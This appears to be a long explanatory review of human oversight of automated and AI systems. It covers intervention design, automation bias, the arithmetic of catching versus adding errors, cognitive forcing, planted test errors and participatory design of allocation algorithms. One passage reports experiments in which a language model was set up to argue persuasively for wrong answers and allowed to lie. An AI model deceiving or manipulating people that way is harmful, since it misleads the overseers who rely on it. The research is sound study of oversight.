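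Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors avoid some of this risk if the overseer knows about the practice and learns afterwards which errors were tests. The experiment with coding agents changed only the text of the request, so approving it could not run the dangerous command. Overseers might still learn to spot tests instead of real faults. An employer could also use the results to discipline them, a danger the paper acknowledges.

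### Pausing, adjusting and taking over

A person who sees a problem should have options besides letting the machine continue or switching it off. Herrmann proposes a range of temporary interventions, after which the machine resumes its normal work. These interventions apply to continuous control and, in a different form, to single decisions.

| Intervention | A car that parks itself | Software that manages a factory's equipment and supplies |
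|---|---|---|
| Pause or reject | Stop until a group of children has passed | Ignore a warning that a pump is about to fail |
| Take over or correct | Steer by hand to avoid a tree | Change the quantity in one automatic order |
| Adjust | Make the car turn further from obstacles this time | Raise the pressure limit for this warning |

Small interventions are easier for a person who has lost track of the situation. The nurse could freeze the drug dose for five minutes without first working out the correct dose, which would give her some of the time to catch up that Bainbridge's operators got by arriving early. Adjusting a limit takes more thought because she has to predict how the software will behave with the new setting.

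Herrmann wants interventions to end by themselves after a set time or event, with a clear signal that the machine has resumed. That way, the automation doesn't stay off because someone forgot to switch it back on. But it could be dangerous if the software resumed while the nurse was still treating the patient, so in that setting it would be safer for the software to ask first. If people repeatedly have to intervene in the same way, Herrmann thinks the organisation should change or replace the system. The proposal is conceptual, and he doesn't test whether people choose the right intervention under pressure.

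### When there is no time for a person

Some failures develop too quickly for any of these designs. Bainbridge thought that the machine should shut the process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where engineers can't provide such a response and the possible harm is unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the system.

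An in-between failure may leave the operator time for a few actions practised until they are automatic. These won't solve the problem, but they can stabilise the process while the operator thinks.

A safe fallback state is a condition the machine can enter without help and remain in until someone is ready. A coding agent can usually stop, because its files will stay as they are. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may cause the crash that braking was meant to prevent. For the woman on the blood-pressure drug, switching off the pump could be fatal, while holding the last dose is safe only as long as her condition stays about the same. The hospital would have to estimate in advance how long that will be and make sure a nurse can reach her within that time.

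For agents, then, much of the time pressure is a design choice. A company can let an agent work freely on copies of files and require approval only before it deletes the originals or sends something outside the company. The overseer then has far fewer decisions to make, and the agent can wait while she makes them.

### Modelling two loops at different speeds

Designers can look for mismatches in speed between the person and the machine before they build anything. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, build on a method that treats the person and the machine as separate decision loops, each with four steps: observe the situation, work out what it means, decide and act. The loops may run at very different rates, and they affect each other wherever one passes information to the other.

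The analyst draws both loops in one diagram and marks every point where information crosses between them. For each crossing, the analyst goes through a list of possible failures, such as a recommendation that is wrong, unstable or too hard to understand in time. The analyst then traces each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented air traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Their example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the recommended order keeps changing. If the software revised the order every five seconds and the controller needed 20 seconds to assess it, she would never finish before it changed. She might ignore the software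 or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The diagram helps the analyst see that both reactions can have the same cause.

One remedy is to make the software keep its recommendation until a new one is better by a set margin. The controller then has time to assess it, but will sometimes be working with a landing order slightly worse than the best available. Larwood and colleagues did not test the method with real controllers, and no one can tell from a diagram how long people need. Someone has to measure that with the people who will do the job, including when they are tired or busy with something else.

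In the hypothetical hospital, such a measurement might confirm that nurses need three minutes to judge a change of dose. Software that changes the dose every minute couldn't wait for their approval. The hospital could slow the software down, let nurses freeze the dose while they think, or have them set upper and lower limits within which the software acts alone. With limits, nurses would no longer judge each dose, but they would choose the allowed range in advance, when they have time to think.

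## How people check recommendations, and what makes them check better

An overseer with plenty of time can still accept a wrong recommendation or overturn a right one. Suppose the software in the invented hospital recommends a patient for the free bed because it has read someone else's blood results. The doctor makes a mistake if she approves it. If the next recommendation is sound and she rejects it because it differs from her first impression, that is also a mistake. Researchers can count these mistakes because everyone could agree on them, unlike the choice between the man and the woman.

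### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Doctors showed this bias long before today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a system's incorrect advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which correct advice made physicians more accurate, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate than they were alone.

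People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their own first impressions. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their own assessment and dismiss it when it doesn't. This habit can lead them to accept bad advice as well as reject good advice. A doctor who always did this would keep her first answer every time, and the software would only make her more confident in it.

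### Counting both kinds of mistake

Two rates describe how well an overseer checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the overseer rejects. The false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations the overseer rejects.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether a patient needs intensive care, and 50 of them are wrong. An overseer who catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 20 and lets 30 through. If she also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 68.

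The same overseer would be useful with worse software and more harmful with better software.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 152 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 46 |

Her review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate ÷ false-override rate > correct recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations

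With 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but she is only ten times as likely. If the supplier improved the software until only 10 recommendations were wrong, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. Her review would still be worthwhile if each error she caught would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as each error she added. The example also assumes only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leads to the right one. With more options, the overseer can reject a wrong recommendation and then make a different mistake.

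A hospital that recorded only the errors its doctors caught would count 20 successes and miss the 38 new errors. It needs both rates to know whether the doctors' oversight helps.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Experiments suggest that people working with an AI often make worse decisions than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each with results for people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

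Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. For tasks such as writing text or making images, there was instead a gain of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable.

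The outcome depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, an arrangement the public tends to prefer for moral decisions.

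Results vary widely around these averages, and the tasks researchers choose may not resemble real work. The comparison with the AI alone matters only where an organisation could let the AI decide by itself. Where law or ethics rules that out, the gain over people working alone is more relevant.

Newer AI has not reversed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong. But the conclusion is more credible because two analyses of almost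 entirely different studies led to it.

The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a division fixed in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such studies may also differ in other ways, so the division may not have caused the better results.

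### When a combination can win

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks, with opposite results. The last column of the table shows the highest accuracy a person could reach by always knowing whether to believe the AI or themselves, calculated on the assumption that their mistakes and the AI's were independent.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ceiling |
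|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People came close to the best possible result on the bird task, but on the review task they would have done better by accepting everything the AI suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A person and a machine together can therefore do better than either alone if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. A doctor who misses the same tumours as the software can't correct it, however carefully she looks. The doctor in the invented hospital adds most when she knows something the software doesn't, and much less when she re-estimates a patient's chance of survival from the same numbers.

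Overseers don't automatically focus on the cases that most need checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts often tried to check all of them, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or examining borderline grades, but the study did not test whether this caught more errors.

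Faas and colleagues draw on Sterz and colleagues' account, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An override button gives them only the power to intervene. Most attempts to improve checking try to give people the knowledge or make them use what they already know.

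### Physicians and a failing heart-sound classifier

A randomised study with 48 physicians suggests that overseers may not notice when a machine stops working (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026). The figures that follow are second-hand, from Neely's short commentary *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

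Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while researchers lowered its reliability from 90 to 60 to 50 to 0 per cent. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only 6 of them (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when asked directly.

The AI's advice was wrong in every case in the last block, so the physicians' accuracy of about 58 per cent means they often rejected it. They seem to have doubted individual answers without concluding that the system was broken.

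Neely gives no figure for physicians working without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the 23-point fall was due to automation bias. Some of it may have come from losing good advice. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block, which may have made those cases harder for anyone.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they got 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 physicians if the groups were equal in size, and Neely reports no margin of error, so chance could explain some or all of the gap. The result is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that doing so helps.

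The study covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. The paper describes its results as initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. Gradual failures should be harder to notice, so this limitation is not very reassuring. The paper suggests that organisations watch for patterns across thousands of decisions, which no individual reviewer could see.

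### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty conclusion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- Some participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Disagreement was meant to make them curious about the AI's reasons.
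- Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form a view of their own.
- Some saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, on the theory that people pay more attention to advice they have requested.

The 199 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

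| Result | No AI | AI with a plain explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing and 72 per cent with a plain explanation. Forcing seems to have led people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

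Cognitive forcing failed to improve overall accuracy in both the heart-sound study and the meal experiment, so their results conflict only for cases where the AI was wrong. Forcing makes people rely more on their own judgment, which helps only if that judgment is good. In the meal experiment, anyone could see in the photograph the ingredient that the AI had missed. The physicians in the heart-sound study had sounds and images that contradicted each other, so their first answers may have been poor.

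Committing to a first answer might even have hurt the physicians. If each case had only two possible answers, an AI that was always wrong would have agreed with every physician whose first answer was wrong. That agreement could have reassured them when they needed to reconsider. This is speculation, but a replication could test it by comparing physicians' first and final answers.

Motivation may matter too. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations and were particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

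The evidence on delays is thinner still. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which a slow algorithm made users more accurate, but in their own experiment the wait did not differ reliably from the other two methods. A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. Delays are also harder to use when decisions are frequent. A 30-second wait is trivial when a doctor is allocating a bed, but it takes up half the available time if the software changes a drug dose every minute.

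Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. In general, the less they trusted or liked a design, the better they did with it when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its interface by asking doctors which they preferred might therefore pick the one that let the most errors through. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

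### Explanations and confidence displays

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, even though explanations are meant to help the overseer notice when the machine's reasoning is bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations. Their newer analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it did not report that explanations helped people and machines together beat the better of the two alone.

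*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, which would explain the mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

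This suggests judging an explanation by how quickly the user can check it. "No promise of a bed on record" is useful to the doctor because she can disprove it with one phone call. A chart of how 40 measurements contributed to a risk score may be just as accurate, but evaluating it would take her longer than examining the patient. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which software broke a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made its output easier to verify.

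A confidence display shows overseers the machine's confidence in its recommendations so they can focus on doubtful cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from these displays either. In the meal experiment, adding a message with the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain worked no better than the explanation alone.

Displaying the machine's confidence can help only if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. The display also adds little if the system already defers uncertain cases, because nearly all the remaining recommendations will have high confidence.

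### Assistants that are always wrong

Overseers may also check badly because they never learn how often the machine is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments. Participants answered two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to defend so that they could make it right or wrong in all of the first four conversations.

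About half of the 420 psychology students in the third experiment held conversations with the model. For each student's last conversation, the researchers picked the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answers | Students received no feedback |
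|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record did not reliably affect whether students gave in to its recommendations, and nearly half gave in to a model that had been wrong every time. With feedback, most learned to resist it.

But feedback also seems to have made students easier to mislead when the model had a good record. Two-thirds of those who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of. Knowing how reliable the model was did not help them recognise a mistake. An overseer of software that is right 95 per cent of the time could likewise come to trust it and accept its errors in the other 5 per cent of cases.

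People may also keep following a model's advice after noticing its errors. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one, but both models persuaded them equally often on the last question. Neely does not say whether the physicians in the heart-sound study got feedback. If they did not, their failure to adjust fully to the broken system would fit this pattern.

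The form of the advice also mattered. The other half of the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer. On the last question, hints persuaded 17 per cent of the students who saw them, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. A recommendation may therefore be harder to check when a system gives arguments for it than when it only states it, much as readers of moral advice can find good reasons for either side convincing.

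The model in these experiments was set up to persuade people and allowed to lie, which is not how a hospital would set up its software. The questions were also hard enough that students got only about half of them right at the start. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would follow bad advice, but the effect of feedback is likely to be relevant wherever overseers rarely find out whether they were right.

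### Training with planted errors

Planted errors can test whether overseers are paying attention, and can also give them feedback if they learn afterwards which errors they missed. Neely proposes combining planted errors with thresholds at which the machine must defer. The proposal is untested, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues give some indirect support for the feedback part.

Training risks making people suspicious of every recommendation. In the example with 50 wrong recommendations, raising the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent would remove another 10 errors. But if the false-override rate also rose from 4 to just over 5 per cent, overseers would wrongly reject about 10 more of the 950 correct recommendations, which would cancel the gain. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, overseers may come to expect them and start rejecting sound advice.

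Training should include correct recommendations that look odd, and overseers should be told when they wrongly overturn one. Errors planted in the training should resemble the machine's actual mistakes. A doctor who practises on absurd recommendations, such as assigning a bed to a patient who has gone home, won't get better at spotting mixed-up blood results.

### A second opinion

A second overseer could catch errors the first one missed. Whether this reduces errors overall depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Suppose each overseer has a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false-override rate of 4 per cent, and they judge the same 1,000 recommendations independently.

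| Rule | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One overseer decides | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Overturn if either objects | 18 | 74 | 92 |
| Overturn only if both object | 42 | 2 | 44 |

Letting either overseer overturn a recommendation catches the most errors but gives by far the worst total. Requiring both to object is the only form of review in the table that improves on the software alone. It also adds little work, because the second overseer needs to check only the 58 recommendations the first rejected. But if missed errors are far more harmful than unnecessary overrides, letting either overseer overturn a recommendation could still be the better choice.

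The machine could also provide the second opinion. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* reports that participants in a study of healthcare AI worried about having to cross-check every area that software highlighted on a chest X-ray. They saw more promise in having a clinician review the scan while the AI checks for errors in the background. These are participants' opinions rather than trial results.

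The calculation for two overseers assumes that they judge independently. If the second doctor can see that a senior colleague has rejected a recommendation, she may simply agree, and many of the 38 wrong overrides would go uncorrected. Software trained on the first doctor's past decisions would have a similar weakness, because it would tend to repeat her mistakes.

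## Designing the system with its users and the people it affects

Even an overseer who catches every mixed-up blood result is using software whose priorities someone else chose, such as favouring the patient who would benefit most from the free bed in the hypothetical hospital. Human-centred design lets users and affected people question those priorities while the team is still deciding what to build.

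### The design cycle

The cycle begins with a study of how people actually do the work. For *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo studied 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. They examined what the people involved considered a fair allocation, and their findings later supplied the factors for an algorithm. In the hospital, a similar study might find that doctors promise beds by telephone and nobody records the promises, so the software can't take them into account.

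The team then lists the system's users and the people its results will affect, and states the values at stake, including those that conflict. It builds a prototype only after this, and the prototype can be as simple as a drawing of the screen. Doctors test it on realistic cases, with the interruptions of a night shift and some wrong recommendations. After the launch, the team reviews overrides, complaints and patients' outcomes, and returns to an earlier step if it finds a problem.

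A well-meant system can fail if its designers skip the early steps. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software built to set school starting times in Boston. Its developers and the city's policymakers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the software.

### People who never see the screen

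Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, concentrates on the steps about people and values. It combines analysing which values are at stake, studying how people understand and rank them, and examining how technical choices support or harm them. It calls people who use the system direct stakeholders, and people who are affected without using it indirect stakeholders. In the hospital, the doctors are direct stakeholders. The two patients are indirect stakeholders, and so is someone in the emergency department waiting for the ward bed that either patient would free up.

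Indirect stakeholders are often hard to reach, so organisations may speak for them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied an algorithm used in municipal services, with city staff as direct stakeholders and ombudsmen and civil-society groups as indirect ones. Ombudsmen know how public services go wrong, but they hear mainly from people who complain.

*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports the criticism that value-sensitive design involves too many people to manage. For example, almost anyone could one day need an intensive-care bed. A hospital can limit the number of participants by starting with those who have the most to lose, but it then has to justify leaving others out.

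Asking people about their values also leaves open who turns the answers into software. Lee and colleagues describe a five-step method called Value Sensitive Algorithm Design, in which designers interpret what stakeholders say and make the trade-offs. If stakeholders say that both promises and survival matter, the designer still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

### High automation with high human control

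The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that good design can provide plenty of both. He rejected the idea, implied by the ten-level scale of automation, that people lose control as machines do more. A digital camera allows both automation and control, because it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. Similarly, software can adjust a drug dose within limits that a nurse sets.

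The main objection is that a photographer has only one camera to control. Herrmann points out that people will have to deal with many automated processes at once and won't have the time or capacity to control each one continuously and in detail, so he prefers occasional interventions. Shneiderman's claim still holds if control means choosing goals and limits, which takes less attention than choosing every dose. But a nurse with ten such pumps may not notice when one patient's limits have become wrong, so designers can't establish that she has high control by testing only one pump.

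Shneiderman also opposes treating AI as a teammate, because people could lose control of it. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator if humans stay in charge. For the hospital, this disagreement matters less than what the doctor can change and when.

### Models that vote on food deliveries

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had people build the decision rule themselves instead of only consulting them. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue chose which organisation received each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whichever was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of organisations received 70 per cent of donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to balance need against distance.

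Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants (counting a couple as one). Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in such things as poverty rate, travel time and weeks since the last donation. A program learned a model of each person's priorities from these comparisons. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared the two models. Ten chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

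One of the five chose rules that predicted 76 per cent of his answers over a learned model that predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. The method also influenced the priorities people expressed. A staff member's rules favoured poor areas, but making paired choices led her to think about daily operations and give more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on those choices.

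For every donation, each model ranks all eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the lowest-ranked recipient in each ranking 0 points, the next one up 1 point, and so on. Participants thought the groups should have unequal influence, and the researchers used the average of their suggestions. The last column of the table shows each group's votes divided by its number of models.

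| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

The researchers tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20 per cent of the total under the algorithm, compared with 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for complete inequality, fell from 68 to 42. The algorithm also chose recipients in poorer areas (a median poverty rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent) and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

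Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so spreading the food more evenly did not require anyone's participation. The algorithm's more impressive result was reaching poorer areas without longer trips. But *WeBuildAI* does not compare the algorithm with a formula written by experts alone, which might have done as well.

The test also left out the dispatcher, who would see the top twelve recommendations and make the final choice. Nearly all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher might know, for instance, that one organisation makes peach pies. But a dispatcher could keep choosing familiar names from the twelve and bring back some of the old inequality.

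### From paired comparisons to weights

Paired comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to choose between two patients than to say that survival deserves a weight of 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the one in the food study, turns such choices into scores:

P(A over B) = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b))

P(A over B) is the chance that a person chooses A, a and b are the two scores, and exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a.

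Suppose the invented hospital asks 100 people who should get the bed, and 70 choose the woman. Only the gap between the scores matters, so the man's score, b, can be 0, which makes exp(b) equal to 1. For the woman's chance of being chosen to be 0.70, exp(a) has to be 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33, so her score, a, is about 0.85.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 60 of the 100 prefer the man to a third patient, who has pneumonia, that patient's exp value is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, and the score is −0.41. The predicted chance that someone prefers the woman to the pneumonia patient is 2.33 ÷ (2.33 + 0.67), or about 78 per cent. If the 100 were then asked and only 65 chose her, no set of scores would fit all three results exactly, and the program would look for the scores that fit them most closely.

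The hospital still wouldn't know why people chose the woman, because the two patients differ in several ways at once. She is younger and would benefit more, and he has a promise. To find out how much weight people give each characteristic, the hospital would need to ask about many pairs of patients in which the characteristics vary separately.

### Weights for kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used this model in software that matches patients with other patients' donors (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*). They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics a policy on kidneys morally ought and ought not to consider. Age was the most common "ought" answer, with 80 mentions, though the researchers had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next, followed by general health.

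The researchers made eight imaginary patients from these three characteristics, and 289 other online workers judged all 28 possible pairs. The table shows four of the eight. The scores are exp values, scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Patient | Chosen in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% of comparisons | 1 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
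| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is about four times the second's, which means that roughly 81 per cent of people would choose the first. Freedman and colleagues stress that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important. They also never asked whether people would give up two patients to save one with a higher score. Their software therefore maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties.

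In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most favoured type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, so tie-breaking could decide which of these patients got a kidney.

Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference. The software needs only the order, so a narrow preference can have almost the same effect as an overwhelming one. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and advise against using these weights for real patients.

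### People who change their answers

A survey can give the software a stable set of weights even if the respondents are undecided. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people the same kidney allocation questions more than once and linked changed answers to response time and, more strongly, to how difficult people found the choice. Weights drawn from easy cases may therefore be more dependable than those drawn from hard cases, where a hospital needs the most help.

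Some changes in people's moral judgments are improvements. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants in the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Others wanted more information before they could judge. Software that treated the two participants' first answers as their true values would preserve their less considered views.

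Researchers can try to distinguish changes of mind from carelessness. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six scenarios within and across five sessions. Someone who gives different answers within one session is probably inconsistent or torn, but someone whose answers are consistent each day and shift steadily over several days may have developed a new view.

The best available reply is to give people time and let them revise their models. In the food study, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 questions after writing rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) contrasts these participants, whose models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices, with visitors to the Moral Machine website, who may have answered hastily.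 Working this closely with each person is realistic for a few dozen people but hardly for a whole country.

### Majorities and missing voices

Pooling everyone's answers can leave a minority with no effect on the decisions. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that Freedman and colleagues' method always chooses the 30-year-old who rarely drank over the otherwise identical one who drank heavily, although some participants disagreed. In the hospital example, 30 of the 100 people would give the man the bed, but a rule that follows the highest score would never give it to him.

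The majority may also be prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues reply that designers can leave out characteristics most people consider irrelevant, such as race, although they admit that subtler bias could remain. Leaving out these characteristics protects people only from prejudices that the majority rejects. Their participants readily accepted age as a consideration, though Germany's ethics commission had ruled it out for self-driving cars. Designers therefore need limits that survey results can't change, and someone other than the majority has to set them.

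*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on assigning students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hinder social justice. If every option is unfair to some families, the families' rankings show only which unfairness they mind least. A survey on the two patients would have the same limitation if the real problem was the hospital's shortage of intensive-care beds.

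Both projects also left out people with a lot at stake. Freedman and colleagues questioned online workers instead of kidney patients and donors, and say that a real system would need to involve patients, donors and hospital staff. The food study included staff from the recipient organisations but not the clients who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them. But clients don't need to understand delivery routes to say whether the hungriest people should come first. The food study's participants were also almost all white. The researchers attribute this to relying on volunteers, and planned to recruit more widely.

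### What a vote can authorise

A rule chosen by a fair vote can still lack legitimacy if the voters had no say in what they were voting on. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. Participants in their study influenced the factors, their weights and each group's share of the vote, which is more influence than participants usually have. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers and found that most projects consulted people on particular settings but gave them no power over key design decisions and no way to reject the system altogether.

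People can have more power when a project starts from a problem of their own. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that Mechanical Turk workers use to evaluate their employers and support one another. People's power also depends on who controls the finished system. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that people who contribute parts of an AI system gain a legitimate claim on how others use it, but the researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally.

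Defenders of participation can reply that the usual alternative, weights chosen by a committee, is worse. Freedman and colleagues describe the committee weights in existing kidney exchanges as often opaque and improvised. A survey with known flaws gives critics something specific to criticize. That is a good reason to publish the survey and its results, but it doesn't oblige patients who never took part to accept them.

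### Participation and acceptance

In interviews, all the participants in the food study said the algorithm and the charity seemed fairer and more trustworthy because the charity was open and included several groups. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the choices were.

One volunteer, by contrast, considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She still wanted a human to oversee the final decision, even though that person would be one of the staff whose priorities worried her.

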